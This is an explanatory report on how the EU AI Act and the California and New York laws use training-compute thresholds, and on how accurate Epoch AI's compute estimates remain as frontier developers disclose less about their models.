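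By spring 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He expected tens of models to pass it within months and saw a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, which became applicable on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned AI tools that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute threshold among the law's provisions. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act raising the threshold.

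The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, when the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

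*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. That is about one person for every two models above 10^25 FLOP, or three for every two above 10^26, based on Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. The real workload will be lighter because some models aren't on sale in the EU and others need little attention. Even so, these figures support the experts' argument about capacity better than their own forecast does.

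The Commission can reduce the workload without changing the threshold by accepting developers' arguments that their models aren't among the most advanced. Under the guidelines, it considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, benchmark results, and other evidence. It doesn't treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level, so an older type of model just above 10^25 FLOP might be exempted from the extra duties. But the developer has to supply the evidence and comply with the rules until the Commission decides, and officials still have to assess each request.

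If the Commission eventually chooses 10^26 FLOP, it will be hard to tell whose advice it followed. Erben and colleagues recommended that number to conserve regulatory capacity, while France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to help their companies. An explanatory memorandum that cited the experts' report or Epoch AI's counts would help show their influence, but pressure from the two governments could still explain the choice.

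### Thresholds in American state laws

California and New York set their training-compute thresholds at 10^26 operations from the start. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

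New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also required a model's training compute to cost more than $100 million. At the chip rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million to $126 million, depending on how efficiently the chips work, so the cost test could have excluded some models that met the compute test. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's, with a $500 million revenue test.

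Neither state's definition cites Epoch AI or any other source for its compute threshold. California's phrase "integer or floating-point operations" also appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which set the same threshold, so the order is the more likely source. Epoch AI could still have helped legislators judge how many models the threshold would cover.

The revenue test deals with part of the problem Kumar and Manning identified. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP will keep rising, but the strictest duties will apply only to companies large enough to afford them. The test also works before training begins, because it uses the previous year's revenue. However, a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train one of the most powerful models and face only the lighter duties.

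From 2027, California's Department of Technology must assess each year whether the law's definitions need updating and make recommendations to the legislature. To do that well, it will need an up-to-date list of the models above 10^26 FLOP and the companies that trained them.

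## 2025 and 2026: accuracy when developers stop disclosing

Officials in California and Brussels need a compute figure for every model they list, but the companies that train the largest models publish few of the details behind such figures. Epoch AI can often still make a rougher estimate, but it has published none for some of the most capable models.

### How much developers disclose

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 models that had probably exceeded the EU threshold by mid-2025. Epoch AI rates nine of the entries as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no figure, only an argument for why the model is likely to be above the threshold. The mix changes with the year of release:

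| Year | Models | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative, with a figure | No figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 17 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025, to about June | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

These counts put Gemini Ultra under 2023 and Meta's unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth under 2025, the years their developers announced them. The share of high-precision estimates stays between 25% and 29%, while the share of models with no figure rises from zero to 42%. A change of one or two models would shift these percentages noticeably. None of the nine high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

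Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 (63%) of the 70 notable base models of 2023. A base model is one with its own main training run.

Disclosure was also poor before 2019. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) sorted 754 of Epoch AI's notable models by what their developers had revealed about environmental impact. Only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018 came with data that allowed even an indirect estimate. Disclosure then improved, and in 2022 developers published energy or emissions figures for 10% of notable models. By early 2025, most new models were again in the "no disclosure" group. These categories are only a loose guide to whether developers disclose training compute, because a developer that releases a model's weights counts as disclosing something even if it says nothing about the training.

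In May 2025, models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they publish, ranks training compute among the most opaque topics. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

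Developers of freely downloadable models often leave out the same details. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) examined 5,227 models with at least 5,000 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Developers reported the training time for only 3.4% of these models and the number of chips for only 7.9%. Outsiders can still count the parameters of such a model, so they need only the amount of training data to estimate its compute.

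### The closed models of 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a compute estimate for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Its summary in late September 2026 still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That summary was out of date in other respects, but the short analyses Epoch AI published between September and November contain no estimate of a new model's training compute. They cover chip sales, smuggling, cyber capabilities and the use of AI in research. The full database may contain an estimate for a less prominent closed model.

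The missing estimates may also affect the best-known growth rate, fivefold a year since 2020. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total growth since 2020 was about 10,000-fold. Growth of fivefold a year would reach that total in 5.7 years, so the trend seems to stop in late 2025, although 10,000 is a round number. If the largest runs had kept growing at that pace after Grok 4, one would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by July 2026.

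### What Epoch AI uses instead

One substitute is the size of the developer's computing cluster. Suppose a company is known to have 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation, the chips would perform about 10^26 operations in 30 days and 3 × 10^26 in 90, so an analyst who doesn't know how long the training run lasted can't narrow the estimate beyond that threefold range. The company may also have used only some of the chips for that run.

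Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers. These figures can set an upper limit on the compute a developer put into one model, but they also include chips used for experiments and for serving customers. The totals are uncertain too, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* admits to having no "great estimate" for the individual companies.

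Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its cost, which executives sometimes mention. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated that training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost by a cloud company's rental price.

Other estimates start from a comparison. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP if Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate is right. Epoch AI instead entered 10^25, the figure Inflection had reported for Inflection-2, because the newer model performs better. This puts Inflection-2.5 on the EU threshold by assuming that a better model took at least as much compute, but Inflection could have improved its methods and used less. If both the 40% and the 10^25 are right,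 GPT-4 used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI had even less information about video models. It put OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 on the list because people preferred their videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because both companies had more computing power.

### Working back from benchmark scores

Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores by applying it to models whose compute was already known. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Two of the seven estimates it lists were on the wrong side of the EU threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model had used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate was 2 × 10^25.

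The largest error shows why using these estimates to study capability is circular. DeepSeek-V2 used about 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. If DeepSeek had kept its compute secret, an analyst would have entered the higher figure. Anyone who then used the data to study how well compute predicts capability would have found a close match, because the analyst had calculated the compute from the scores. Unusually efficient models are the best evidence that compute is becoming a worse guide to capability, and this method makes them look ordinary.

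Epoch AI tells researchers to leave such estimates out of that kind of study. It also didn't apply the method to models trained to reason step by step, such as o1, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was newer than the models in the comparison. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a curve fitted to models from 2024 would overestimate the compute of a 2026 model about ninefold. Limiting the method this way keeps some bad estimates out of the data but leaves several of the newest models without an estimate.

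### When an estimate can't settle a model's status

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate could be off by a factor of three, the true value could be as low as about 0.7 × 10^25, so the estimate can't establish whether the model is above the EU threshold of 10^25. If a developer reports the same figure and it is accurate to within 30%, the margin the Commission allows, the true value is at least 1.4 × 10^25 and the model is above the threshold.

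| Accuracy | True value if the estimate is 2 × 10^25 | Estimates too close to 10^25 to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30% | 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Within a factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 to 3.1 × 10^26 |

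Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models on its list. Even if all of these figures were accurate to within a factor of three, which is generous for the low-precision ones, 13 models would be too close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold to tell which side they fall on. If developers provided figures accurate to within 30%, that number would drop to six. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

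### Why growth rates are more reliable

Some errors cancel out in a growth rate. If Epoch AI overestimated the compute of every model threefold, the ratio between one year and the next would stay the same. But models would seem to reach a given compute threshold too early. If compute grows fivefold a year, they would seem to reach it about eight months early, because that is how long compute takes to triple.

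An error at one end of the series changes the estimated growth rate. If compute grows fivefold a year for five years, overestimating the last value threefold gives a rate of 6.2-fold a year, and underestimating it threefold gives about 4-fold. Over only two years, the same errors would give 8.7-fold and 2.9-fold a year. Epoch AI fits its trends to many models, so one bad entry matters less than in this example, and random errors partly cancel.

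This protection weakens as developers disclose less, because the errors are no longer spread evenly over time. Epoch AI could count operations for many older models, but it has to infer the compute of several recent ones from scores, costs or hardware. If those methods tend to overestimate compute, they raise only the recent end of the series and exaggerate growth.

Missing data can also hide growth. Stanford HAI found that reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but it thinks actual counts have probably grown more, because several of the companies with the largest models no longer publish theirs.

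### Which models are missing

A trend can also be biased even when every figure in it is correct. Few recent models have had time to collect the 5,000 citations that would make them notable, so they more often have to qualify through cost, a large number of users or a record result. These criteria probably favour expensive models, so the compute of a typical notable model may seem to grow faster than it does. The trend among the five largest models avoids this problem, but a missing estimate for one of those five distorts it more.

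Epoch AI examined how notable models without compute figures might affect its forecast of how many models will exceed compute thresholds, and found the effect small. It extrapolated past growth to 88 notable base models in 2025, 61 of them with known compute, and 155 in 2030, 140 of them with known compute. This implicitly assumes that the share with known compute will rise from 63% in 2023 to 90% in 2030, but for the largest models that share has recently been falling.

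Late additions to Epoch AI's database can also change a published finding. Stanford HAI's chapter on research and development lists 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, while the web version, *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35. The most likely reason is that the web version uses a later copy of the database. If so, the 14 extra models would turn the chapter's reported fall in notable models, from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, into a rise, unless the later copy also had many more models for 2024.

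### GPT-5 and the limits of an accurate figure

Even an accurate compute figure can be a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

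Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used around 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, the stages that follow it. New post-training techniques for step-by-step reasoning then let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and still spend $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI says the tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

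OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time, training data and computing power for experiments, while Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding.

The comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. Epoch AI gives no FLOP figure for GPT-5. It concludes only which model's final run used more compute, which requires less evidence than estimating a figure.

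According to the same analysis, GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing so quickly that it would soon make up much of the total. Developers would then have to increase the whole budget to keep improving their models. Epoch AI ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its capabilities index in September 2026, but outsiders can't check the prediction without a published compute figure.

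GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A regulator who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would have put them in the wrong order, even with OpenAI's exact figures. More disclosure can correct inaccurate compute estimates, but regulators still have to test the models to measure their capability.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs would have grown 56-fold in that time. The models trained with the most compute, such as Llama 4 Behemoth, weren't clearly the best.

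### Three problems with compute-based rules

Also in 2025, Epoch AI published an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. They argue that compute was a reasonable proxy when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90–99% of training compute, but that three problems have since made it less reliable.

**Some compute adds more capability per operation than the rest.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably built on. By one estimate, the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A rule that only adds up operations would treat the two models as almost the same. But o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training.

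**Compute totals leave out some of the compute that developers use.** In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train, but most rules count only the compute used to train the small model. Most rules also leave out reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training budget, an unusually high share. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate such data, but President Biden's order and Epoch AI's own totals do not.

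A finished model becomes more capable with tools. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's Claude a much better programmer by giving it access to other software, without further training.

Google DeepMind trains models that these rules cover, so its staff have an interest in how governments change them. But the writers don't call for abolishing compute thresholds. They accept that developers roughly know a model's compute in advance, that others can audit it afterwards, and that the most capable models will probably still be among those with the most compute. Their suggestions include research into better compute measures, more evaluations, and rules for applications or whole organisations. They see compute as a way to pick models for scrutiny, much as Heim and Koessler do. They thank Sevilla and Alexander Erben for comments.

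The first two problems could quickly get worse. The writers estimate that compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, reasoning training that starts at 10% of pre-training compute would match it within five months if pre-training stays the same size.

### Later disclosures and corrections

Outsiders rarely find out whether an estimate was right. Epoch AI could partly check its chip estimates against Nvidia's shipment totals, but no developer of a leading closed model appears to have later published a figure that confirms or refutes Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute.

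Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times its estimate for GPT-4. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying the team had been "aiming for another 10x jump". The blogger tmychow states as fact in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. That would be about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, above the American threshold of 10^26, while Epoch AI's estimate is below it.

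Tootoonchian described an aim, so his remark doesn't refute the estimate. But Epoch AI's later analysis of GPT-5 also suggests a higher number. It assumes that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million and estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and OpenAI paid the same price per operation, $200 million would have bought about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Both costs are rough and the companies' prices surely differed, but the estimate for GPT-4.5 may well be about three times too low.

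If Epoch AI revised a model's figures, a reader would have trouble finding out, because the changelog doesn't cover figures for individual models. It has only three entries, the latest from July 2025, and none records the rise in the citation requirement for notable models.

### A false jump in the number of models

Epoch AI's figures can also become wrong when others repeat them. *Epoch AI May 2026* (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026), an article on a website for compliance teams, reported that frontier training compute had grown about 44-fold a year since 2023. It also reported that the number of models above the EU threshold had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks, and warned that companies using the old count were out of date.

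Both claims conflict with Epoch AI's own data, which show compute growing fivefold a year and 33 models already above the threshold by mid-2025. Growing 44-fold a year for three years would multiply compute by about 85,000. Starting from GPT-4, that would mean a training run more than 3,000 times larger than Grok 4's.

The mistake may have come from a site that repackages the database. According to the chart caption in DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models*, the median model's compute grew about 44-fold "from 2023 to 2024 alone". The caption also gives the same rate for 2010 to 2022 as Tech Jack Solutions, 3.8-fold a year. Someone could have mistaken the one-year change in the median model for a continuing yearly rate at the frontier. The match suggests this but doesn't prove where the number came from, because Tech Jack Solutions had no working link to its source. The 44-fold jump may itself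 partly reflect which recent models count as notable.

Tech Jack Solutions announced a surge in its headline, though it warned readers that the reasons for the higher count were unconfirmed and might include a change of method. A compliance officer who believed the headline would have thought that some 18 models had just come under the rules, when most had been on Epoch AI's list for about a year.

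Luccioni and colleagues found that such losses of context were common in 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use. In 75 of them, journalists gave an energy figure for a query without mentioning its uncertainty or source. Many used an estimate based on a remark by Alphabet's chairman, who has no connection with OpenAI.

### What could check the data

The European Commission may already hold some of the best evidence of how accurate Epoch AI's data is, because providers have the training records and must notify it about models above 10^25 FLOP. It could test Epoch AI's counts by publishing the number of notified models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, without disclosing any company's figures. The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would show which models Epoch AI had missed or wrongly included,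 except for models that aren't on sale in the EU or whose providers have successfully contested their status. It wouldn't show how accurate the individual estimates were.

An auditor with access to a developer's chip records and training logs could calculate a model's total training compute and state whether Epoch AI's estimate was within a factor of three, without revealing the true number. Audits of even ten or twenty models would be a first real test of Epoch AI's confidence labels, provided that the auditors, not the companies, chose the models.

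Rules requiring developers to publish the size of their training data would help less. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a rough dataset size could support a general estimate of training compute, but not of the compute used for versions the developer never released. The estimate also requires the number of active parameters, so dataset size alone often wouldn't show whether a model was above the EU threshold.

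Rival estimates exist for some of the models that Epoch AI leaves out. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, uses a figure of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, "probably Mythos 5", Anthropic's model, and possibly also for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, Grok 4 has not been the largest training run for some time. But the post's author isn't sure which model the figure describes, and outsiders who guess from the same announcements and chip counts can easily make the same mistakes. A second estimate is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the electricity a data centre drew during training.
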